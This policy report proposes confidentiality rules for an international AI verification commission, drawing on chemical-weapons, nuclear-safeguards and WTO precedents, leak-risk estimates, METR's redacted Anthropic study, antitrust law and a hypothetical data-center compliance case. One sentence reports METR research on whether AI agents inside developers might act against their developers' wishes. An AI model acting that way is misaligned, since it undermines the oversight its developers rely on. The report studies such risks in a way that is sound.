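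The company can influence the confidentiality level of its data only through its own government. Under BIS's *Part 718*, the American rules on chemical companies' data, a plant must point out its secrets to the host team during an inspection. The US government then marks what it shows the inspectors as protected or highly protected.

Staff must handle a document with a high classification more carefully, but a state cannot use the classification to conceal a breach or withhold data that other states are entitled to see. An AI commission would need the same rule. Otherwise a government could give its list of chips the highest classification and refuse to show it to anyone.

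The OPCW avoids holding the most sensitive papers. In most inspections, process diagrams, site plans and customer lists can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit. As far as they can, staff store other data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Every job has a written description of what its holder may see. The OPCW gives a government 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read data about that government's territory.

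Under the OPCW's rules, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, regardless of intent or harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation. The Director-General must investigate when a state alleges a breach, and can suspend a suspect or stop their pay during the investigation. Former employees can lose financial entitlements and the chance of another job at the OPCW. In a serious case, the Director-General can waive a person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, and its policy leaves compensation to member states.

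The OPCW has much less power over a government that leaks. The Director-General can demand an explanation and take the matter to the Executive Council, but the state has to bring any prosecution. The two sides can also take their dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries mediation first and writes a report if that fails. The report is not binding unless the dispute is between two states that agreed in advance to arbitration.

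### Sensitive designs under nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's rules are older, and *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) discusses them as one of four precedents for the chemical treaty. Countries with civil nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had worried that inspectors would carry their technology to foreign competitors. The standard agreement, from the early 1970s, therefore requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and may not pass what it learns to other states, apart from limited reporting to its governing board.

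A state can ask the agency's inspectors to study an especially sensitive design on the state's premises. The agency then takes no copy, provided that inspectors can return to examine the design again. A state can also reject a proposed inspector. An AI commission could apply both rules to a workload log. Inspectors would need to be able to return because they would have no copy of the log, and they may not notice a contradiction until another document arrives months later.

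### Airbus, Boeing and the reading rooms

In 2005 the United States and the EU each took the other to the WTO over aircraft subsidies. The EU began its case about Boeing on 27 June (British government, *Trade in large civil aircraft*, 2022), and a panel to hear the American complaint about Airbus followed on 20 July (WTO, *Report of the Appellate Body*, 2017). The two companies were not parties, but the governments could not argue about lost sales without the companies' prices, bids and plans. In a later stage of the Airbus case, which examined whether the EU had complied with the first ruling, the EU filed the business case on which Airbus had launched the A350 XWB to try to show that the aircraft would have gone ahead without government loans.

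The panel separated business confidential information, whose disclosure could harm a company, from highly sensitive business information, whose disclosure could cause "exceptional harm". The higher level had to cover the manufacturers' actual prices, material from sales campaigns, business plans and production costs. It could not cover an index of price movements, or the terms of a loan unless they revealed any of this information. If the panel rejected a marking, the government that had filed the document could lower the marking or withdraw the document. Each side also had to supply a redacted version that still made sense. In the public version of USTR's *First Written Submission of the United States* (2019), pairs of brackets mark where confidential information was removed.

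For the higher level, each side could name up to 30 officials and 20 outside advisers. An outside adviser could not work for an aircraft maker, a supplier or an airline, and had to answer to an enforceable professional code, directly or through another adviser. The rules made an exception for outside lawyers whom a manufacturer had hired for the case, so Boeing's outside lawyers could qualify to read Airbus's prices, although Boeing's own staff could not. A lawyer who passed on those prices could lose the right to practise, which is a stronger deterrent than any penalty the panel could impose. Six other governments, including China's, took part as third parties, but none could see the highly sensitive data.

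American officials had to read Airbus's secret data at the EU's delegation in Washington, and European officials had to read Boeing's at the US mission to the EU in Brussels. Each office kept the data in a locked room, on a sealed laptop or on discs for a computer with no network connection. Readers could not bring in recording or transmitting devices and had to sign a log of what they had read. They could take out only handwritten notes or aggregated figures. The two sides did exchange the secret appendices to their written arguments, on discs that nobody could rewrite, because lawyers needed them to prepare replies.

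### Complaints about the handling of secrets

The first dispute came from a gap in the rules of the original case. Those rules required the parties to return or destroy confidential data at the end of the panel process, but not if that process ended in an appeal. The case was appealed, so the United States kept the EU's data and used them again in the later stage. The EU called this unreasonable. In October 2012 the WTO panel ruled that the United States had not broken the rules, because they did not require it to destroy the data. The panel had already closed the gap in its own rules, and it refused an American request to reopen it.

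In May 2013 the EU accused Americans with access to its confidential information of showing it to an economist, Chetan Sanghvi, before he was on the approved list. The United States had added him to the list on 15 May. His report, dated 21 May, referred repeatedly to two confidential EU exhibits, yet he had not visited the EU's reading room since his approval. The EU asked the panel to reject the report and remove both Sanghvi and whoever had briefed him. The United States called the accusation "absolutely false" and said he had done much of the work from non-confidential documents, including the non-confidential parts of the two exhibits. The panel asked for a fuller written account and, after receiving it, found no reason to doubt the denial.

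The panel may well have been right, particularly as the report contained no secret data. But judging by its ruling, the panel did not question Sanghvi or the people who had briefed him before deciding, and a reader who had broken the rules could have written the same denial.

In the same month, the United States emailed confidential answers without proper security. It admitted the mistake and sent its readers a reminder. The panel took no further action but noticed that its rules required "secure" email without defining the term.

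The precautions also caused delay. The United States delivered one secret disc instead of two, made its secret exhibits available in Brussels four days late and supplied the full version of one exhibit 11 days late. The panel gave the EU 14 more days to comment. By the end of June 2013, the panel was complaining that the United States had made more procedural errors than the size of the case could easily justify, but it declined to exclude the disputed evidence.

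None of these rulings found that Airbus's secrets had reached Boeing, but that is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a salesperson who knew a rival's price could use it without leaving a trace. The disputes are better evidence that two governments will keep exchanging company secrets under imperfect rules, because these two were still doing so in 2019.

The panel's rules covered only the evidence in its own case. The two sides called a truce in 2021, and in July 2026 the EU agreed to extend its suspension of tariffs (Corry 2026, *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft and parts*). In October Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained that his office had received "no details" about a record €3 billion loan from the European Investment Bank to Airbus (Naharnet 2026, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*). He said the lack of information threatened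 the truce (Lawder and Shepardson 2026, *USTR Greer tells EU that loan to Airbus threatens trade truce*). In a panel case, named American officials might have read most of the loan's terms at the lower level of secrecy. An AI commission should adopt its handling rules at the start and keep them in force between disputes.

### When the reader is the other government

The OPCW and the WTO panel each put an intermediary between the government that supplied a secret and the government that wanted to use it. A commission of two governments has no secretariat, so each government's secrets go directly to its rival's officials. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

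If a Chinese delegate read an American developer's workload log and described it to a developer in Hangzhou, the American company would have almost no chance of winning a case against the delegate. American courts generally give foreign officials immunity for official acts, diplomats have wider immunity, and either can go home. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies that included Westinghouse, and a decade later none had stood trial. A Chinese developer would have just as little chance against an American delegate.

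Only the courts of the delegate's own country can easily punish the delegate for a leak. The OPCW's policy addresses a similar problem with the observer whom an accusing state may send to a challenge inspection if the inspected state agrees. The accusing state is responsible for protecting any secret the observer learns and must have effective penalties for leaking it. An AI agreement should impose the same duty on both governments. This would deter an official who wanted to sell a secret, but not one whose superiors had ordered the leak.

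### Which remedies would work

Since punishment is so uncertain, the most useful remedies limit what a reader can take away. **Reading without copies** is the best of them, but it protects a long document much better than a short one. A reader can memorise the ten or so figures in a notice of a training run. A workload log of 10,000 jobs with six fields each has 60,000 entries, so a reader who memorised 30 would leave with 0.05% of it. Those 30 might be the most valuable entries, however, and the handwritten notes the WTO allowed would have let a patient reader take many more, so notes made in an AI reading room should stay there.

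The WTO's choice of reading rooms was convenient for readers, but the same choice would be riskier for AI developers' records. An American office in Beijing that held American developers' records would be an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. The parties could instead put the rooms in Geneva and leave workload logs with the developers, where readers could consult them during inspections.

Restricting company data to a list of named readers makes a leak easier to trace, but 50 readers per side is too many for that. The WTO's rules denied access to aircraft makers' employees but allowed it for officials whose ministries supported those companies. An AI commission should exclude officials whose ministries support AI developers, because both governments fund, promote or buy from their own developers.

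**Access logs** show who could have leaked a secret, but not what those people later told others. The EU knew that Sanghvi had not been to its reading room, but a colleague could still have told him what was there. Logs are worth keeping because they are easy to keep and shorten the list of people to question.

**Suspending the exchange** is the one response a government can make alone. It would hurt a rival that valued the data. But a government that wanted to hide a training run could invent a leak and stop declaring. Any suspension allowed should therefore be brief and cover only the kind of data that leaked, so that the injured party can protect its companies and the agreement as a whole can still be checked.

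**Compensation from the company's own state** means the company doesn't have to sue a foreign official. The American chemical weapons act already provides for it when inspectors leak information. Having to pay also gives the company's state a financial reason to watch the exchange closely. But the government that leaked the data pays nothing unless it has agreed to reimburse the company's state.

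### A draft confidentiality clause

The text of the clause is in italics, and each part has an explanation after it.

1. *The party that declares an item marks it as confidential or reading-room data, after consulting the company. A marking never excuses a party from showing an item that this agreement requires.* Two levels are enough for two delegations. FLOP totals, research shares and test results would normally be confidential, while opened records of unreleased models would go to the reading room. The company knows best what would help a competitor, but its government must make the decision because it owes the declaration.

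2. *A party may use the other's data only to judge compliance with this agreement. It may not give them to any company, or to officials who fund, promote or buy from AI developers.* This adds the limit on domestic use that the Cold War commissions' privacy rule lacked. It would also stop either government from using a declaration in an export-control case.

3. *Each party names up to 15 readers, with their jobs, at least 30 days before they see any data. The other party may reject three a year without giving reasons. Only named readers may be present when a session discusses reading-room data.* Fifteen should cover the commissioners, a few analysts and the interpreters, who hear everything. The limit on rejections stops a party from excluding every competent reader. The WTO panel also made people without approval leave the room before anyone mentioned a highly sensitive figure. A company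 witness could stay only for questions about the witness's own employer.

4. *Reading-room data stay in a room that the declaring party controls. Readers bring in no devices and take out no notes. Both parties keep a copy of the access log.* Readers still have to tell their capital what they found. They could send an agreed conclusion, such as "the records support the declared total", much as the WTO panel could publish conclusions from secret evidence without revealing it. If the two sides cannot agree on a sentence, the reader may report only whether the records support the declaration.

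5. *The duty of secrecy has no end date and survives this agreement. A party returns or destroys its copies of company-level data two years after receiving them, or when the agreement ends if that is sooner.* An unlimited duty costs little, because nobody has a legitimate reason to reveal an old training record. The fixed date avoids the gap that let the United States keep Airbus's data. The parties could agree in writing to keep a particular document longer if a compliance question still depended on it.

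6. *If a party reports a suspected leak, the other must within 14 days give its logs to an examiner from a third country and make its readers available for questioning. The parties appoint the examiner in advance, and the examiner's findings of fact are final.* The examiner supplies a little of the independence that a secretariat would provide. The power to question readers goes further than the written explanation that the WTO panel accepted. A government could still coach its readers or refuse to produce them, and the examiner should be free to treat a refusal as evidence of a leak.

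7. *A party that has reported a suspected leak may withhold company-level data of the same kind for 90 days, or for longer if the examiner confirms the leak. It must still declare every run above the threshold, but may leave out the company's name and the exact dates.* The injured party can protect its developers while the examiner works. Since it must still declare the size of each run, a false accusation would not let it hide one lawfully. National totals and sealed records would continue to arrive as usual.

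8. *Each party makes disclosure by its readers a crime and compensates its own companies for leaks by the other party's readers. If the examiner confirms the leak, the other party refunds the compensation.* The company gets its money from its own government and does not have to wait for a foreign one. The refund is the least enforceable promise in the clause, since no court could collect it. The parties could make it more credible by each paying a deposit into an account in a third country when the agreement takes effect, from which the examiner could order payment.

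## Judging the risk that data reach commercial rivals

Strict confidentiality rules slow a commission down, so the parties need a rough estimate of how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do. The other government could pass a developer's data to its own companies, or the developer's own government could let a domestic rival see them. An expert who learned them in the commission could take them to a new job. A competitor could also work them out from the commission's published findings. Much of the evidence on these risks comes from the chemical and drug industries, where companies had the same worry in the 1990s.

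### What Congress's advisers expected in 1993

Before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied how inspections would affect American companies. Its report, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), concluded that inspections might "only marginally increase" the threat of industrial espionage. A spy would have to get onto the right inspection team, know what to look for, and find it in a part of the plant that the inspection covered. Bribing or blackmailing an employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper.

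The office had figures on ordinary spying from a 1992 survey that eleven chemical companies answered. Eight of them reported attempts to take their secrets, with 21 incidents in all. Six of those incidents cost a total of $86.25 million. Current or former employees took part in 37% of the incidents, and foreign firms or governments in 35%. The sample is tiny, and companies that had lost secrets were probably more willing to reply.

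A trial inspection at Monsanto's plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested this risk more directly. The team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and whose only job was to collect information that a competitor could use. In two and a half days of looking at equipment and auditing records, the engineer deduced enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The office called this a possible worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team. That is a fair point about how often real inspectors would spy, but the test also showed how much one competent person can learn on a short visit. An engineer who spent the same time with an AI developer's workload log would probably learn more, because the log records the experiments directly.

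### The record since then

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no government or plant operator had complained by 1993 that the IAEA had leaked a trade secret. The OPCW's record looks similar. Its Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes over leaks, was not asked to mediate any between 1997 and 2016 (OPCW, 2016). In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) told members that they would work through a mock case and were well equipped to act "if called upon".

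The best-known breaches at the OPCW were political. *Denying the Obvious*, an account of the disputes over chemical attacks in Syria, describes how Russian agents were caught trying to hack the organisation's wifi. Russia also secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. It then broke the rules when its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted the report at a news conference. The OPCW's members can suspend a government's rights, as they did with Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this takes a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus.

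A lack of complaints is only moderate evidence that commercial secrets stayed safe. A company's first sign of a theft is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product for less, and the company cannot tell from that how the competitor learned to make it. Still, the OPCW has carried out thousands of industrial inspections, and if secrets had regularly reached competitors, at least one formal dispute would probably have followed. This record is a good reason to expect few leaks from the staff of a neutral body, but it is a weaker guide to an exchange in which officials of a rival government read the data themselves.

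Criminal cases are more relevant to that exchange. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Xu's target was a commercial design that Chinese manufacturers wanted. American officials have long said that they do not give stolen secrets to American companies, but a Chinese developer cannot check this. Each side should therefore assume that the other's officials might pass on anything that would clearly help their own industry. Spies might get the same data without a treaty, which reduces the added risk but does not remove it.

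### Leaks at home

An American developer's closest competitors are mostly other American developers, and they could use a leaked method immediately. The Office of Technology Assessment found that American regulators generally protected company data well, but that some of it leaked. It cited a 1992 study for the chemical manufacturers' association, which found that many chemical companies obtained their competitors' compliance reports under false pretences, by hiring consultants or law firms to request them without naming the client. The study also suggested that a trained engineer could reconstruct a secret process by combining facts that were harmless separately.

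Officials can also release data by mistake. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency accidentally released the formula of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup to a lawyer who had requested records. An AI statute would prevent this kind of release if it exempted treaty reports from records requests, as the chemical act does for confidential business information.

Evidence about company experts is indirect. There is no well-known case of an adviser to an arms control delegation taking a competitor's secrets to an employer, but few advisers have been in a position to do so. Ordinary employees, however, have taken company secrets to rivals. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working for Chinese technology companies. Ding had access to the files through his job at Google.

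The Office of Technology Assessment had a related concern about chemical inspectors, because many of the best candidates would come from industry and might plan to return. Some analysts wanted to bar inspectors from working for private companies for at least five years after they left the inspectorate. Few AI researchers would accept a ban that long.

### The drug industry and the protocol of 2001

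Fear of leaks can help defeat an agreement even if few leaks would have occurred. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had put together a complete text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying that it would endanger confidential business information and national security and would do little to catch or deter a country that cheated. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

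The trade association of the large American drug companies had objected for years to visits to plants that were not under suspicion, though it was more willing to accept investigations prompted by evidence. Its members had a stronger reason than chemical companies to fear visitors. A drug maker may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces more of a medicine, and a competitor could grow the strain from a few stolen cells. A chemical sample reveals what a plant makes, but it cannot reproduce itself. Model weights are more like the microbe than the chemical sample, because anyone who copies them has the product.

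Supporters of the protocol answered by citing trials. Britain and several other governments had run practice visits at drug, vaccine and biotechnology sites, and reported that hosts could protect their secrets while visitors learned enough to judge a declaration. The draft protocol also let the host decide how much access to give on routine visits. Supporters complained that the United States had published little from trials at its own commercial plants, so nobody could compare its fears with the results.

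Opponents reasonably replied that most practice visitors worked for the host's own government or a friendly one and had no reason to steal anything. The trials therefore showed that a careful host could keep secrets from honest visitors, but the companies were worried about dishonest ones. The protocol's weak access rules made leaks less likely, but specialists from industry and universities whom the Stimson Center consulted in 2001 thought that the planned visits would reveal too little to be useful.

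Besides industry's objections, the rejection reflected the Bush administration's wish to protect American research on defences against germ weapons and its doubt that any inspection system could verify the ban. But the companies' objections had already helped to weaken the visits during the negotiations, and the administration then criticised the text partly for being weak. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this by running tests like Monsanto's before they settle the text. An AI company could have an engineer from another part of the business spend two days with the version of a log that foreign readers would see, and write down everything a competitor could use. No secrets would leave the company, and governments would have evidence of what the expert visitors that companies fear could learn.

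### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Competitors can also learn from an assessor's published conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had to manage this risk when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees on the study, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

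METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores suggested that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

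Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. According to METR, some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the published argument from benchmarks is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make.

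Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, and for some of this material the concern is plausible. A competitor that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had hit and which it had overcome could skip months of failed experiments. But a company can also leave out information that would help the public more than a competitor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

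The omitted doubt would not have helped anyone build a model, but it mattered for judging whether Anthropic had crossed a limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

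Some assessments depend less on secrets. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Measuring how fast a company's research is progressing requires more of its research secrets than that study did.

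### When a commission has to show its reasons

Suppose China asks whether an American developer has broken a cap on capability research. The American delegation answers that experts found no breach, but that it cannot show the evidence because a competitor might use it. China would then have to take the word of the government it suspects. METR has a stronger claim to trust because it is independent of both the company and the government, yet people still want to see its evidence.

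One of them is Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons and wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company declined on 4 December to provide the unredacted report. In its reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. If Anthropic will not show the evidence to legislators in an allied country, it is unlikely to volunteer it to a commission with Chinese members.

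A developer should therefore not have the final say over evidence that a finding depends on. Its government should hear the company's objections and then decide what to disclose. The commission should treat a claim as unproven if the supporting evidence is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing summarised or redacted audit reports and giving complete ones to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A commission could give the full report to the readers each government has named. The public version should state, as METR's did, whether the conclusions depend on missing evidence.

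A developer will fight much harder to withhold evidence about the purpose of its research than to withhold chip counts and dates, so the choice of limit matters as much as the rules on redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is close to the figure that a cap on capability research would depend on. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this. It would still need rules on jobs with developers. One member of METR's team had received and declined an offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict had to review the work.

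### What three months of progress is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier. If the growth is steady, *m* months of progress multiply a chip's effective compute by 6^(m/12), which is about 1.57 for three months. If a competitor with 50,000 chips learned three months' worth of methods, it could do work that would otherwise take about 78,000 chips.

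Anthropic spent about $4.45 billion a quarter on compute in the first half of 2026. For a competitor that spent the same amount, the leaked methods would be worth another $2.5 billion of compute if the advantage lasted the whole quarter. If the competitor would otherwise have gradually found the same methods, and nothing else, during those three months, the benefit would be about $1.2 billion. The developer whose methods leaked could lose more or less than the competitor gained, depending on how many customers it lost.

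These calculations assume that everything a developer learned in three months leaks at once. The FLOP total in a notice would be worth far less to a rival, because it reveals no training method and is mostly a clue to when the next model is due. A workload log could be worth a good part of the full amount. The chance of a leak is unknown, but even a 2% annual chance of losing the full $2.5 billion would mean an expected loss of $50 million a year, compared with the nearly $18 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute. An expected loss of that size is a good reason to provide reading rooms and compensation, but not to refuse to declare training runs.

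The sixfold estimate may already be too low. If algorithmic progress has doubled in speed, as METR's finding for Anthropic might suggest, efficiency would grow 36-fold a year, and three months of progress would have the same effect as having about 2.4 times the compute.

Delayed reporting reduces the value of a leak because competitors discover many methods themselves in the meantime. The table assumes that, at the sixfold rate, a competitor would need six months to discover the methods recorded in a log independently. The delay runs from the start of a forbidden 58-day training run.

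| Delay before the other party sees the data | Value of the methods to a competitor | State of the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 times the compute | Just begun |
| 1 month | 2.1 times | About half finished |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | Finished a month ago |
| 6 months | No gain | Finished four months ago |

With a three-month delay, the commission could never stop such a run while it was under way. The parties should therefore set different delays for different kinds of information. A notice with the developer's name and the planned FLOP should arrive before the run starts, since it reveals plans but no methods. Sealed records should also arrive promptly, but the commission can wait six months to open most of them.

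This schedule works poorly for a cap on capability research, because the evidence of a breach is in the logs. A developer could exceed the cap for half a year before a foreign reader saw the first sign of it. If the parties want the cap anyway, independent readers should examine the logs as they are written, and foreign readers should see them only after the delay.

### Antitrust law and shared data

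Competitors that deliberately share data raise a different problem, because they may use the data to stop competing. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who had sent one another detailed reports of their sales, prices and stocks. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to circulate summaries that did not identify individual companies.

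American regulators once gave hospitals a rule of thumb for exchanging data with competitors. A survey was normally safe if an outsider collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none made up more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it shows why it is difficult to protect AI companies' data by combining them. A total for Alder, Birch and Cedar would have failed both the five-provider minimum and the 25% limit, because it would cover only three companies and one of them holds 60%.

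If Anthropic learned when OpenAI planned to release its next model, it could delay its own or keep its prices up. The agreement's purpose would normally raise serious antitrust concerns too, because developers that promise one another to do less capability research are agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

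The subscribers' case is difficult if they have only public statements. Companies are allowed to ask the government for a law that would restrict all of them, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove a conspiracy. But a conditional promise can come close to an offer. Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. If a competitor privately accepted those terms, this policy position would become much more like an agreement.

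Reports required by a treaty statute would mostly avoid the problem, because each developer would send its own data to the government without making any agreement with a competitor. The problem would return if officials passed the data on, or if engineers from several developers discussed their plans in a technical group. A voluntary trial exchange would be the most exposed, because no law would require the companies to take part.

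Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect such a trial. The president or a delegated official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness programmes. The government can then bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement normally expires after five years. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate their response to the pandemic.

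A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. It loses the defence if it acted in order to break the antitrust laws. The company has to prove that it qualifies, so it could still spend years in court. Congress exempted section 708, but not section 705, from the Act's expiry date. If most of the Act lapsed on 11 December, the government could lose its clearest power to demand data but keep its power to protect companies that shared them voluntarily.

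The section fits an agreement to exchange data better than an agreement to do less research. Congress wrote it to support preparedness and expand production, and doing less research is hard to describe as either. A court might accept that sharing FLOP totals helps the Pentagon understand Chinese AI, but reject the same argument for a private limit on new models. The defence also doesn't apply abroad, so a European regulator could still investigate.

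In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices. The makers answered that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed, largely out of respect for China's interests. Chinese developers would probably make the same argument if they were sued for limiting research as Beijing had ordered. American developers would want equally clear protection at home.

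Congress could declare in the implementing statute that a company does not violate antitrust law by making a required report or obeying a limit in the agreement. This protection should not cover any discussion of prices, customers or release dates.

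## Resolving a compliance question about a company

A commission's rules get their hardest test when one government suspects a particular company in the other's territory. The commission has to find out what the company did while the answer is still useful, using records the company would prefer to keep private. Since no AI commission has done this, the following case is invented. Several of its deadlines come from chemical weapons rules, which set out how one government can question another about a private plant.

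### Twice the declared power

In this hypothetical case, States A and B have agreed to give notice of every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Hazel, a cloud provider in State B, owns a data center with 100,000 H100 chips. It tells its government that half of them will be off throughout June while it replaces network equipment, and B repeats this in its declaration. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site should have drawn about 70 megawatts in June. A's satellite images of the cooling plant suggest that the site drew about 140 megawatts all month.

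Such a site is easy to watch. Scher and colleagues think data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably track sites a tenth as large. But the images show only that the chips were on. To estimate how much training they could have done, A's analysts assume that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

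100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just over the threshold. At 30% of top speed, the total is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and B did not have to give notice. The total crosses the threshold at about 38.6% of top speed, but satellites can't measure that percentage. If A's power estimate is 10% too high, the total falls below the threshold even at 40%. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for training, and then even 30% gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

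A therefore has good evidence that the declaration was wrong about the power, but only weak evidence of an undeclared run. It should ask why the site drew twice the expected power, a question B can answer without having to deny an accusation.

### Asking without exposing the source

A's commissioner should begin with a private call. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) argues that governments can build confidence privately more easily than they can resolve concerns in public. It found that formal requests for clarification under the chemical and biological weapons treaties made the matter very public. A closed commission reduces that problem, but B's ministries still learn from a formal question that A suspects something. The private phase should last no more than a week, and B should order Hazel to preserve its records on the first day, because logs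 are easy to delete.

If the call does not settle the matter, A files a compliance question. A must name the site, the dates and the discrepancy, but need not say how it learned of them. A could buy commercial thermal images that show the same thing as its secret ones and submit those instead. The agreement could also let each party request power readings from, say, 20 declared sites a year without giving a reason. A could then include Hazel's site in a batch of routine requests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting meters that could supply such readings remotely. The readings would reveal few of Hazel's secrets because they cannot show what the chips were computing.

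A may need to reveal more if it later wants to visit the site, because an American judge, for example, would need evidence before issuing a warrant. Under the chemical weapons procedure in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the company's notice of a challenge inspection must include the accuser's appropriate evidence or reasons, so the company could learn part of the case against it. An AI statute should let A show some evidence only to the judge.

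### Sixty days

The table proposes a timetable, counted from the day A files its question.

| Day | Step | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A files the question | How much evidence to give |
| 1 | B confirms that the companies are preserving their records | Whether to restrict a run or model in the meantime |
| 2 | B's national authority sends Hazel written questions | Which records to request first |
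| 9 | Hazel answers | Whether to object to any request |
| 10 | B answers A | Whether to admit an error |
| 15 | A replies | Accept the answer or ask again |
| 25 | B gives a second answer at a special session | Whether to bring a company witness |
| 35 | Inspectors visit the site if doubts remain | Whether the owner consents |
| 60 | The commissioners sign a record | Close the question or refer it to the two governments' leaders |

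The ten-day limit for B's first answer comes from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The answer must include enough information to resolve the concern and explain how that information resolves it. The requirement to explain is worth copying, because without it B could send 5,000 pages of electricity records and leave A to interpret them. Under the same article, a government can take a concern to a special session of all the parties if it has not been resolved within 60 days.

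BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives an American company five working days to supply the information its government needs to answer. Those five days take up a calendar week, which leaves the government three of its ten days for everything else. The bureau makes this schedule workable by contacting the company before sending the official request.

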